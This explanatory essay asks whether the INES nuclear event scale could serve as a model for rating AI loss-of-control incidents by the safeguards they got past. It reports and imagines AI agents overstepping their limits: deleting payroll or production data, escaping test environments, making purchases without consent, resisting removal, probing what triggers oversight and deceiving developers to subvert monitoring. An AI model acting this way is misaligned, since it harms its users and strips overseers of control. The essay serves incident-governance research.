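# The nuclear event scale as a model for rating AI loss-of-control incidents

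## What the nuclear event scale is and what loss of control of AI means

National authorities use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to rate events involving radiation from 0 to 7, so that the public, journalists and engineers can tell how serious each event was. Level 0 means no safety significance and Level 7 means a major accident, such as Chernobyl. The scale also covers events that hurt nobody. If some safeguards at a plant fail but others keep radiation from escaping, the authorities can rate the event by which safeguards failed and which remained. Developers and users of artificial intelligence (AI) face similar events, in which a system does something its operators did not authorize, one or two safeguards fail, and another stops the system before anyone is harmed. It is an open question whether the nuclear method can rate those events too.

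### Origin and growth of the scale

In the 1980s, several accidents at nuclear facilities drew international press attention, and governments had no common way to tell the public how bad an event was, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, created the scale with the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich industrial countries. The NEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2010), a notice for the scale's twentieth anniversary, places this work in the aftermath of the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

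The two agencies first convened their experts in 1989, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *INES Rating Information and User's Manual*, and the scale followed in 1990. The experts drew on scales already in use in France and Japan. France had created its scale in 1987, modelled on those for earthquakes, wind and avalanches. The IAEA relied extensively on the French scale, according to *The INES scale of nuclear incidents and accidents* by ASN, the French regulator.

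At first INES covered only nuclear power plants. Revisions over the next eighteen years extended it to other civil nuclear installations, the transport of radioactive material, and radiation sources used in hospitals and industry. The 2008 edition of the manual, which the IAEA printed in 2009, combined the rules for all of these. By 2010, 69 countries had adopted the scale. In April 2018, delegates from 51 states reviewed a draft revision that took account of the Fukushima accident (IAEA, 2018).

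INES is a means of communication. The IAEA is firm that authorities should not use it to decide on an emergency response or to compare the safety of plants or countries. It covers only safety in civil uses of radiation, so it excludes sabotage and other malicious acts.

### Seven levels and three areas of impact

Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". The designers aimed for each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below it, but nobody measures severity on INES the way seismologists measure the energy of an earthquake. The French regulator ASN describes the criteria as partly objective and partly subjective. The designers also wanted a clear gap between Chernobyl and less severe events, which is why the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island is rated Level 5 and an event that kills one person by radiation is rated Level 4.

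A rater assesses each event in three areas and uses the highest resulting level as the rating. The first area, people and the environment, covers radiation doses to individuals and releases of radioactive material. The second, radiological barriers and controls, applies only at facilities that handle large quantities of radioactive material. It covers events such as a core that melts while the radioactivity stays inside the building. The third is defence in depth, the use of successive safeguards so that one failure alone does not cause an accident. Here the rater assesses how far the safeguards failed, even if the failure had no consequences.

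The examples below come from the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, a leaflet for the public. A dash means an event cannot reach that level through that area alone, or does not register there.

| Level | People and environment | Radiological barriers and controls | Defence in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986: widespread effects on health and environment | – | – |
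| 6 Serious accident | Kyshtym, Russia, 1957: waste tank explodes, significant release | – | – |
| 5 Accident with wider consequences | Windscale, UK, 1957: release after a fire in a reactor core | Three Mile Island, US, 1979: severe damage to the core | – |
| 4 Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999: fatal overexposure of workers | Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux, France, 1980: one fuel channel melts, no release off site | – |
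| 3 Serious incident | Yanango, Peru, 1999: severe burns from a radiography source | Sellafield, UK, 2005: large release, all of it inside the installation | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989: fire disables safety systems |
| 2 Incident | Atucha, Argentina, 2005: worker exceeds the annual dose limit | Cadarache, France, 1993: contamination reaches an area where the design did not expect it | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006: a single cause degrades the emergency power supply |
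| 1 Anomaly | – | – | A plant breaches its operating limits |

Even in the first area, the main criterion for Levels 4 to 7 is the amount of radioactive material released, not the number of injuries. Raters convert that amount into an equivalent quantity of one isotope, iodine-131. The IAEA explains that a prompt evacuation can keep doses small after a grave accident, so a rating based on dose alone would hide what had happened at the plant. Ratings in the second area depend even less on harm. Three Mile Island, for example, reached Level 5 because of damage to its core.

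### Why an event without consequences gets a rating

Most radiation events are failures of equipment or procedure that injure nobody and release nothing. The IAEA reasons that if only actual consequences counted, all of these would be rated Level 0, and the scale could not distinguish a trivial fault from a near miss. The founders of INES therefore agreed from the start that it should cover potential consequences as well as actual ones. Even with potential consequences included, ASN rates several hundred French events at Level 0 every year.

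A recent Finnish case is a mild example of the rule. In October 2025 workers at the Loviisa nuclear plant were removing old waste from an underground repository to send it to an ordinary landfill when they measured more radioactivity in one drum than the records showed. The drum held a little uranium oxide left over from fuel tests in the 1990s. Staff always take this measurement before such a transfer, and it caught the error in the records. Nothing contaminated left the site and nobody received a dangerous dose, but the plant's operator could not entirely rule out that an outsider might have come into contact with the material. The Finnish radiation safety authority, STUK, confirmed a rating of Level 1, which it announced in *Kirjanpito ei kertonut mutta mittaukset löysivät uraanioksidin* (2026).

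At the other end, a near-accident at a power plant with no safeguards remaining is rated Level 3. This is the highest rating an event can get on defence in depth alone because, according to the IAEA, such events involve only an increased likelihood of an accident, with no actual consequences. Only activities that could have caused an accident of Level 5 or above if every safeguard had failed can reach Level 3 this way. The maximum is lower for a small medical or industrial source because the worst possible accident is less severe. The rater works out the level from tables that combine the extent of the failure with the size of the hazard.

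Under the cap, a reactor that came within one fault of a meltdown is rated one level below an accident that killed one worker, although most people would probably rather know about the reactor. The IAEA's reason justifies some cap below the accident levels, since an accident that happened should not rank below one that only might have. It does not show that the gap between a near-accident and a death is tenfold, or that the cap should sit at the same level in a field where the worst accident is of a different size. ASN cautions that the number of minor incidents at a facility has no strict correlation with the probability of a serious accident there, so many low ratings should not be read as a forecast.

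### Defence in depth

The fullest account of defence in depth is INSAG-10, *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group. It sets out five successive levels of protection at a plant, so that if one fails, the next comes into play. These levels are unrelated to the seven levels of severity on INES.

The first line is prevention through cautious design with wide margins, sound construction and well-trained staff. If the plant strays from normal operation, the second line detects and corrects the deviation, for instance through automatic limits on reactor power, relief valves and regular inspection. The third line consists of engineered safety systems for accidents the designers foresaw, such as a broken coolant pipe, and is meant mainly to protect the core from damage. The fourth line is accident management, which deals with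 accidents beyond those the designers foresaw. Operators try to regain control with whatever the plant still has, including any source of fresh water for cooling, and above all they protect the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material in. The fifth line is the off-site emergency response, which includes radiation monitoring, sheltering, evacuation and controls on food.

Early plants had only the first three. Engineers added the rest as they studied severe accidents, especially Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They found that most severe accidents develop slowly. Accident management depends on this, because it gives staff time to diagnose the fault and restore a failed system before the core is damaged.

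The lines of defence must be independent, so that a failure in one does not spread to the next. The IAEA treats this independence as a key element of the approach. Fire, flood and earthquake are dangerous because each can start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. Engineers therefore keep duplicate equipment physically apart and use different kinds of equipment for the same job. The IAEA also tells operators that having several lines of defence does not justify running a plant while one is missing.

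Under INES, the rater looks at the systems that would have to fail before an accident could occur, such as the outside power supply and then every essential diesel generator, rather than counting the physical barriers between the fuel and the outside world. In a water-cooled reactor, those barriers are the fuel material, its metal cladding, the boundary of the coolant system and the containment. At facilities other than operating power reactors, the rater groups these safety systems into safety layers, each a safeguard or group of safeguards that works independently of the others and can prevent or limit an accident. The first four lines of defence all count towards the rating in some form. The IAEA explains that off-site response does not, because it changes the actual consequences, which the rater has already assessed under the criteria for people and the environment.

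### Loss of control and oversight layers

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal in ordinary language and works towards it in a series of steps, using tools such as email, a web browser or a company's files. Suppose a small firm gives an agent access to its file store and asks it to clear out one old project folder. The firm has four safeguards. The agent's permissions confine it to that folder, and an employee must approve each deletion. A separate program monitors the agent and can halt it. An administrator can also cut off the agent's access.

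Each of these is a candidate for an oversight layer, which is a safeguard that can prevent, stop or limit unsanctioned action by an AI system. Oversight layers correspond to safety layers and must likewise be independent of one another. If the permissions and the approval step both depend on one settings file, a single mistake in that file can defeat both, so counting them as two layers would overstate the protection. Backup copies of the firm's files help it recover from a deletion but do not restrain the agent. Their closest nuclear equivalent is the off-site emergency response, which INES does not count as a safety layer.

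Now suppose the agent tries to delete the payroll records. Its permissions should have kept it out of that folder, and the approval step should have made it wait, but both fail. The monitor stops the agent before it deletes any files.

Loss of control means a situation in which an AI system acts outside what its overseers sanctioned and they cannot readily stop or correct it. The agent met only the first condition, because the monitor worked and the administrator was available to step in. If the monitor had missed the deletions and the administrator's command had failed, the event would have been a loss of control even if the files were worthless, because the definition does not require harm. The event was instead a precursor, which is an event that does not become an accident but makes one more likely.

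An outcome-based rating, which goes by the harm done or the control lost, would put this event at or near zero. It would do the same if only the permissions had failed and the approval step had worked as intended, or if three safeguards had failed and the administrator had caught the agent at the last moment. A safeguard-based rating would differ across the three cases because they left the firm with different amounts of protection. The nuclear scale therefore raises the question of whether an AI incident that harmed nobody should be rated by the safeguards it got past.

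## The case for rating AI incidents by the safeguards that failed

The case for a safeguard-based rating begins with the idea that an AI system can come close to escaping control without harming anyone. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests its boundaries without crossing them, finding out what it can access, what triggers oversight and what goes unnoticed. Nobody is hurt, and public databases of AI incidents generally leave such events out. Yet Gomez and her co-authors think this behaviour may be "the most important early warning for loss-of-control trajectories".

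As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an AI incident scale with levels like those of INES and rules for assigning them, though a little-known proposal may exist. The case must therefore draw on work with other aims, most of it about which incidents developers should report rather than how to grade them.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, comes closest to a scale. It looks at how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity define loss of control, then sets out three degrees of its own: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The degree depends on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Persistence partly depends on safeguards, since harm is easier to interrupt while the means of interrupting it still work. But an agent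 stopped by its last safeguard, before it did any damage, would probably score as low on both measures as an agent stopped by its first.

Gomez and her co-authors studied INES, along with incident rules from public health, finance, aviation and other fields, but they took a different lesson from it. Under a 1986 convention, a state must notify the IAEA of any nuclear accident whose radiological consequences could cross a border, however mild the accident is at home. The INES rating is separate and triggers no legal duty. An AI scale could also keep notification separate from rating, so that a developer would not have to settle on a rating before warning anyone.

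### An incident as a weakened safety case

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, goes furthest in applying nuclear practice to harmless AI failures. Ortega proposes a US law that would require developers to write a "national security case" before releasing one of the most capable general-purpose systems. This is a type of safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate under stated conditions. The developer might claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber threat, split that claim into narrower ones about what particular users could do with the system's help, and support each with test results.

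An incident would then be "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case". The developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause with extensive access to the system, and require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

Ortega defends the definition with examples from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Nuclear operators must report an event that could have caused a fault in the backup system for removing residual heat, even if no fault occurred and nobody needed the system. In 2024 an operator in Connecticut notified the NRC that a plant's secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours. The containment helps hold back radioactive material after a core meltdown, but nothing suggested that a meltdown was coming. Operators must also report when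 certain emergency systems, such as emergency core cooling, start up, even if they work properly, because something must have triggered them.

Ortega prefers checking an event against a list of claims written beforehand to using the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. The staff on duty at a developer may include no expert on water plants or power grids, and they would struggle to judge plausibility in a hurry. The list gives them something definite to check. A safeguard-based scale would need such a list too, since a rater cannot count the safeguards that failed without knowing which ones should have been working. If a safety case includes the claim that a monitor will halt any attempt to leave a test environment, the rater knows that the monitor is an oversight layer and that it has failed if it doesn't halt an attempt.

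However, Ortega's definition only separates events that weaken a claim from those that do not, so it does not amount to a rating. It also covers more than failed safeguards. If a developer claims that its system cannot help a novice attack an electricity substation and the system then does so, the developer has misjudged the system's abilities, and there may have been no safeguard to fail. Developers could also reduce their incident counts by making fewer claims. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the government review each case before release to make sure it contains at least the broad claims. How much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim remains open.

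A further gap, which matters more for loss of control, is that the proposal covers only systems the public can already use. It would miss an agent that got past its safeguards during a developer's internal tests. Ortega notes that developers could in principle also write such cases for internal use.

### The criteria for international escalation

Gomez and her co-authors, from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, address the later decision of when to involve other countries in an AI incident. They narrowed 27 possible considerations to eight and arranged these as a flowchart. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause of the incident and whether the incident is in scope. Three kinds of event then go straight to international escalation, even without confirmed harm: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of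 a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a system's escape from its developer's control.

For any other incident, the assessor checks whether it belongs to a wider pattern and rates the severity of the harm on a five-point scale. A rating of 4 or 5 is enough to escalate the incident. A lower-rated incident can still qualify if it is spreading across borders or has done irreversible harm that affects other countries. At the end of the flowchart, a near miss that reveals a poorly controlled risk can lead to an "alert", which informs other countries or offers them support without mobilising a full response.

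The team tried the criteria on ten documented cases and on variants of them. Five led to escalation:

- a state-backed group's use of Anthropic's coding agent for espionage in several countries
- the mass production of sexualised images of people without their consent, using the chatbot Grok
- psychological harm to chatbot users across several companies
- an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence
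- the seeding of AI training data with Russian disinformation

Two cases led to an alert. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, an AI coding agent looked into a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution and publicly attacked the maintainer. The team discarded the remaining three cases. One was an alleged poison plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, and another was the military use of AI to select targets. In the third, OpenAI had allegedly not alerted the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

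The criteria cover some dangers before harm occurs, and the pattern check covers harm spread over many small events, but both depend on someone noticing the events. Intelligence services, journalists and media auditors found the Russian influence campaign, which left no signal in any developer's systems. A shorter version of the paper adds that rules built around single events miss ongoing conditions, such as the risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts that, according to OpenAI, roughly 500,000 people a week showed while using ChatGPT.

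The test provides little evidence about loss of control because only the coding agent seems to have acted on its own initiative, and nobody has identified its operator or the model behind it. Nobody outside knows what safeguards it had, so a rater could not say which ones had failed. In the discarded OpenAI case, the company's systems reportedly flagged the user's conversations, and the alleged failure lay in what people did next. A loss-of-control scale would also leave this case out because no AI system had exceeded its authority, but the same breakdown between monitoring and staff response could let a runaway agent continue.

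Having only one grade of "alert" is a further limitation, because an agent caught by the third of four safeguards would probably get the same rating as one caught by the last. INES was designed to distinguish such events.

### Harm comes too late to guide action

A developer that discovers the theft of its model's weights usually cannot see what the thieves do with them. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that if the rules require harm to be confirmed before an incident is reported, the report may come too late for anyone to intervene. Two cyberattacks that did not involve AI illustrate the problem. The SolarWinds attackers went undetected for about fourteen months, and their compromised updates reached roughly 18,000 organisations. NotPetya struck so many machines almost at once that there was no time to respond, and it caused more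 than 10 billion dollars in damage.

Loss of control makes the delay worse, because people need control to repair anything else. The escalation paper separates halting a harmful process from regaining the ability to direct, modify or shut down the system behind it. If the responsible people can never regain that ability, the paper treats all later recovery as impossible too. An outcome-based rating would then be most informative when overseers could do the least about the incident. Software incidents may also leave less time to respond than most severe reactor accidents do.

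This is a good reason to pay attention before harm occurs, but a weaker reason to count safeguards. A rule that escalates every escape from a developer's control would also prompt early action, without a count. A rating would not help much during an emergency either, and the IAEA rules out using INES for that purpose. An AI rating would mainly help developers and regulators see what to fix before the next incident.

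### Near misses are more numerous than accidents

Banking regulators treat the frequency and size of losses separately. A near miss costs a bank nothing, but it is evidence of how often the conditions for a loss arise. International banking standards therefore have banks use near misses when they assess possible future losses. Aviation authorities run dedicated reporting systems for near misses, and European law on hazardous chemical sites covers "dangerous occurrences" as well as accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on such experience to argue that reporting could help people learn from AI failures, and notes that nobody has yet introduced it widely for AI.

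The argument is stronger for catastrophic loss of control than for banks, because there are no past catastrophes to study. Near misses are the only events that can show how the safeguards work under real pressure, and an outcome-based scale would put nearly all of them at the bottom.

How much we can learn from near misses depends on the records, which are poor. The AI Incident Database, the largest public collection, excludes flaws that have not caused harm. The OECD merged near misses into a broader category of hazards because its experts could not reliably tell them apart from other harmless events. Both collections depend heavily on press reports, and over a third of recent incidents have no known developer. Reports of discrimination by AI systems fell in 2025, but there was no evidence that the problem had improved. Similarly, a rise in reported near misses could mean that systems had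 become more dangerous, or only that more people had started looking.

The French regulator's caution against treating minor incidents as a forecast of disaster also applies to AI. Near misses are better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how likely a disaster is, which is a reason to record which safeguards failed rather than simply count incidents.

### A failed safeguard can be repaired

An engineer learns little about what to change from a report that forty customers lost money, but can identify the part to repair from a report that the approval step let through an unapproved deletion. The second report is also useful to other developers with a similar approval step. For this reason, Gomez and her co-authors would send an alert about a near miss whose cause may exist elsewhere.

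Ortega gives two cases in which the NRC changed its rules after an event. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led to a fire safety research programme and, in 1980, new rules. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stationed at least two of its staff at every plant and began to calculate explicit accident probabilities. These cases show that regulators can turn an event into lasting improvements, but they only partly support a scale that rates near misses. Three Mile Island was an accident, so it would have been rated on an outcome-based scale too. The fire rules took five years, and an AI developer may replace its systems many times in that period.

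Some AI safeguards are also easier to repair than others. An administrator can correct a permission setting in minutes. To fix a fault in what a model learned, the developer may have to retrain the model, at such expense that the escalation paper counts some of these faults as irreversible in practice.

### Matching AI safeguards to nuclear ones

For facilities other than operating power reactors, the IAEA asks a rater to identify the worst possible consequences and then count the safety layers. These give a basic rating, which the rater can raise if several safeguards failed from the same cause, if procedures were inadequate or if the event revealed a poor safety culture. A safety layer must be effective against the accident and independent, and the table applies these two tests to six common AI safeguards. The comparisons with nuclear safety layers are analogies, and no regulator has adopted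 them.

| AI safeguard | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Would it count as an oversight layer? | What would show that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for intended behaviour | Cautious design and sound construction | Not once the system has made an unsanctioned attempt, since training has already failed by then | The system attempts something that nobody sanctioned |
| Restricted permissions and isolation | Shielded enclosures with interlocks on their doors | Yes, but as a single layer if both depend on the same settings | The system reaches a file, tool or network outside its limits |
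| Monitoring with power to interrupt | Automatic reactor protection system | Yes, if it can act in time; a monitor that only keeps records would not count | The monitor misses the action or halts it too late |
| Human approval | Operators following a written procedure | Yes, if the person understands the request and can refuse it | The system acts without waiting, or the person approves without a real check |
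| Outside parties' defences | Partly the outside power supply, partly the off-site emergency response | Only if "accident" means harm rather than loss of control | The system gets into an outsider's computers or accounts |
| Shutdown and recovery | Reactor shutdown and accident management | Shutdown would count; restoring lost data would not | The command to stop has no effect or comes too late |

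Training makes unsanctioned attempts rarer, much as careful construction makes broken pipes rarer at a reactor. But if a rater counts training as a failed safeguard every time a system misbehaves, every incident starts with one failure and the count is less informative. It makes more sense to count only the safeguards meant to deal with the attempt, and to account for training by measuring how often such attempts occur.

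Outside defences are harder to classify. Suppose an agent leaves its developer's network and tries to enter a hospital's records, and the hospital's own security stops it. INES counts a reactor's outside power supply even though the plant's operator may not own the grid, so a defence can count without belonging to the operator. It must act before the accident, however, which is why off-site emergency response does not count. The hospital's security is therefore a layer if the accident is harm to patients, but not if it is the developer's loss of control, which happened before the agent reached the hospital. Counting the hospital's security would also give the developer a lower rating because the hospital had been careful. A scale for loss of control should therefore report outside defences separately and not count them.

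Independence is hard to establish for the other safeguards as well. A person who approves an agent's requests may see only the agent's own description of them. A monitor may be an AI model with the same training as the agent it watches, and may share its weaknesses. In either case, a single weakness could defeat two safeguards that look separate. INES allows a higher rating when several safeguards fail from one cause, which it calls a common cause failure.

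When the small firm's agent tried to delete the payroll records, two of the firm's four oversight layers failed. India's nuclear regulator, AERB, describes Level 1 as minor problems with "significant defence in depth remaining", and at Level 3 no safeguards are left. Judged only by its failed safeguards, the event would fall between those levels or near Level 1. But nuclear ratings also depend on the worst possible outcome, and losing one firm's payroll records would not be a catastrophe, so the event would get a low rating. The same two failures could get a higher rating if the agent had access to a power grid.

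### The unsanctioned attempt as the initiator

In nuclear rating, an initiator is an event that requires the safeguards to work, such as a loss of outside power. In a loss-of-control incident, the closest counterpart is the AI system's attempt to do something unsanctioned. At the small firm, the agent's attempt required the permissions, then the approval step, then the monitor to work.

For operating reactors, the IAEA has separate rules for events with a real initiator and events without one, and an AI scale could keep that distinction. If the firm's staff discovered that the monitor had been off for a week while the agent behaved perfectly, there would be a failed safeguard but no initiator. The plant in Connecticut without its secondary containment was a similar case. The IAEA also has rules for potential events, such as a structural defect that has not yet caused a failure. An AI counterpart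 would be a flaw in an isolated test environment that an engineer finds before any system exploits it.

When no initiator has occurred, the seriousness of a failed safeguard depends partly on how often initiators are likely to occur. A week without a monitor is more serious if the agent makes an unsanctioned attempt every day than if it makes one every ten years. Developers could estimate the rate from their own records of past attempts, though a new model might behave quite differently from its predecessor.

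A rater would also need a rule for repeated attempts. An agent can try the same forbidden action a thousand times in an hour, and thousands of copies can do so at once. Gomez and her co-authors describe a similar problem in incident databases, where the same facts can appear as one serious incident or as ten thousand minor ones. The AI Incident Database records one incident for each distinct type of failure and lists notable cases as variants. Under that approach, a thousand identical attempts would count as one initiator if the permissions blocked them all. A single attempt that also got past the monitor would be a separate event with a higher rating.

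Unlike a power cut, an AI system's attempt may be aimed at the safeguard itself, for example at switching off the monitor. Losing outside power does not normally damage the diesel generators meant to replace it. A fire or flood at the plant is a closer comparison, because it can damage the generators too.

### A harmless test failure could rank above a real harm

Suppose a powerful agent escapes its isolated test environment, the monitor misses the escape, and an engineer shuts the agent down before it affects anything outside. Another agent wrongly cancels several hundred orders at an online shop, and the customers lose some money. A safeguard-based scale could rate the escape as more serious, which would seem perverse to the customers.

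INES already produces this kind of ranking. It puts the fire at Vandellòs one level above the overexposure of a worker in Argentina. If an electric shock kills a worker at a nuclear plant, the event gets no rating, because it does not involve radiation. INES has never ranked events by total harm, and a scale for AI loss of control would not do so either. Its guidance would have to state explicitly that a rating does not measure what the victims are owed.

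The nuclear rules also limit how far the ranking can depart from actual harm. Harmless events are capped at Level 3, so none can outrank a death from radiation. The worst outcome an event could have had also limits its rating, so a test of a weak system with no access to anything important would stay near the bottom even if every safeguard failed. The test failure can outrank the cancelled orders only if it could have led to something much worse, and in that case the ranking seems right.

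A more serious concern is that a company that tests its systems hard will find more failures than one that barely tests them, and so would collect more ratings. Rating only the safeguards that were supposed to hold during the test would partly address this. If engineers switch off a monitor to see what an agent will do, the missing monitor would not count as a failure, but an escape from the test environment would. California's law on frontier AI similarly excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit.

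Aviation deals with the incentive by requiring investigators to look for ways to prevent accidents and not to assign blame. Gomez and her co-authors consider that rule essential to getting enough reports. The rule would be harder to follow with a public scale, because headlines about a Level 3 event will usually name the company that reported it.

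## The case for rating by outcome: harm done or control lost

Most people who hear of an accident first want to know what damage it did, which they can learn from an outcome-based rating but not from a count of failed safeguards. Such a rating can measure either the harm an AI system caused, or how far people lost control of the system and how long they took to regain it.

Rating by harm and rating by control lost can give different results. Suppose the small firm's agent deletes the payroll records and then, for an hour, ignores the administrator's command to stop while doing nothing else. The harm is whatever the firm spends on restoring the records from its backups, but the loss of control lasts an hour even if the repair is cheap.

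### Definitions built on harm

The OECD separates AI incidents, which have led to harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) extends the OECD's definition of an incident to cover attacks on AI systems, and lists four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. If a monitor stopped an agent just before it deleted the payroll, the event would be a hazard at most. The same would be true if the agent's permissions stopped it at once, and the OECD's terms do not rank either event above the other.

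The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, the companion to the escalation paper, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) write that all four require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. They also doubt that developers can apply the definition, because developers have no measurable threshold for "serious" harm to health. Before developers could use the clause on rights, someone would have to map every relevant obligation and work out what a breach of each would look like in a developer's data.

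California's law is more specific. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents", of which the law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
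- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

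An earlier version of California's SB 53 relied less on harm. Legislators amended it in September 2025 to address opponents' concerns. One change narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the final hearing. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the law, explains that theft of model weights and loss of control now count only if someone is hurt. A model that escaped its developer and ran for a week without injuring anyone would not meet the law's clause on loss of control.

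### California's exception for deception

The clause on deception requires no injury or damage, and Gomez and colleagues identify it as the only trigger in the Californian and European laws that applies without confirmed harm. It is close to a safeguard criterion because it concerns what a model does to the controls and monitoring around it. On a plain reading, it even covers a failed attempt, since the text requires the model to use deception to subvert the controls but does not require it to succeed.

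The clause also covers models that a developer uses internally. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident arose from internal use, whereas Ortega's proposal would have left out systems that the public cannot yet use.

The clause is a narrow test of failed safeguards, though. If a model passes through a wrongly set permission and hides nothing, the safeguard has failed as completely as if the model had lied, but the clause does not apply. Nor does it apply if the model deceives only the customer running it, because the developer must be the target. The clause also requires a "materially increased catastrophic risk", so somebody must judge what the event could have led to. INES raters make a similar judgement when they work out an event's maximum potential consequences, the worst outcome physically possible if every relevant safeguard failed. Finally, the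 clause has no grades of severity, so deception that defeated one control is a critical safety incident just as deception that defeated all of them is.

### A five-point scale of harm

By Bieringer and colleagues' count, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards held more than 16,600 entries in July 2026, and the AI Incident Database held more than 1,500. Grading incidents by severity is a newer task. Bieringer's team wrote the scheme behind a European standard for reporting attacks on AI systems, but they leave severity scores to future work.

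One scale already in use comes from the AI Risk Repository, a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Gomez's team adopted the scale for their escalation flowchart. An assessor scores each category of harm separately on five levels, the top two of which are "severe" and "catastrophic".

Their trial included a near miss at Moltbook, where security researchers got into the exposed database. The actual harm scored 2 or 3, but it could have scored 4 or 5 if an attacker had used the access tokens.

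The scale was also hard to apply to harm that had plainly occurred. At the peak, people used Grok to produce about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score 2 or 3 and the whole pattern 4 or 5. But they also report that the case never reached 4 in any one category of harm when measured against the scale's quantified descriptions. It scored 3 in several categories, as did the psychological harm to chatbot users, and the scale has no rule for combining scores. The rating therefore depended on whether the assessor considered a single image, a category of harm or the whole case. This weakens the claim that outcomes, unlike safeguards, can be rated without judgement.

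### Rating by how much control was lost

Rating by control lost seems to suit loss-of-control incidents better than rating by harm done, but experts disagree about how lasting the loss must be. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* describes systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* points out that an agent that cheats on a test could meet the first definition, but no system on the market when the playbook appeared in late 2025 would plausibly have met the second.

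The paper tried to settle the matter by reviewing what researchers meant by loss of control. It covered 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 scenarios had enough detail to estimate an economic cost. Six of the estimates came from published figures for similar disasters, and the other six were the team's own rough calculations. They ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, the higher figure representing human extinction.

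The team then placed the scenarios on a scale from 0 to 100, using the logarithm of the cost C in dollars:

score = 100 × log₁₀(C) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

An event that costs a thousand dollars scores 20, and one that costs a billion scores 61. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is 1.4 billion dollars, a score of 62. That figure is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least a billion dollars. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell between the two boundaries and four above the upper one.

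In one bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. The AI resists removal, but people eventually take the affected systems offline. The damage is great, but the event falls outside the strict category because people regain control.

Two real cases illustrate deviation. A coding agent deleted a company's production database after being told to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator bought goods for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest offer, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before making a purchase. A rating based on safeguards would record that this consent check failed. The Playbook puts both events in its lowest category, along with every other AI incident known at the time, and does not regard them as losses of control, though it allows that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal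 mine".

The main weakness is how the team measured persistence, the part of their scheme that concerns control. They define it as the difficulty of preventing further unintended actions by the system and of interrupting the harm already under way. But the scenarios contained too little detail to estimate persistence separately, so the team used the same dollar figure for it as for severity, and every point lies on the diagonal of their graph. Under this method, a system that nobody could shut down for a year would be rated a deviation if it did little damage, while a trading system that lost two billion dollars in a minute would be rated a bounded loss of control even if an operator then switched it off without difficulty. The authors acknowledge that money may be an imperfect proxy and that their boundaries are inexact.

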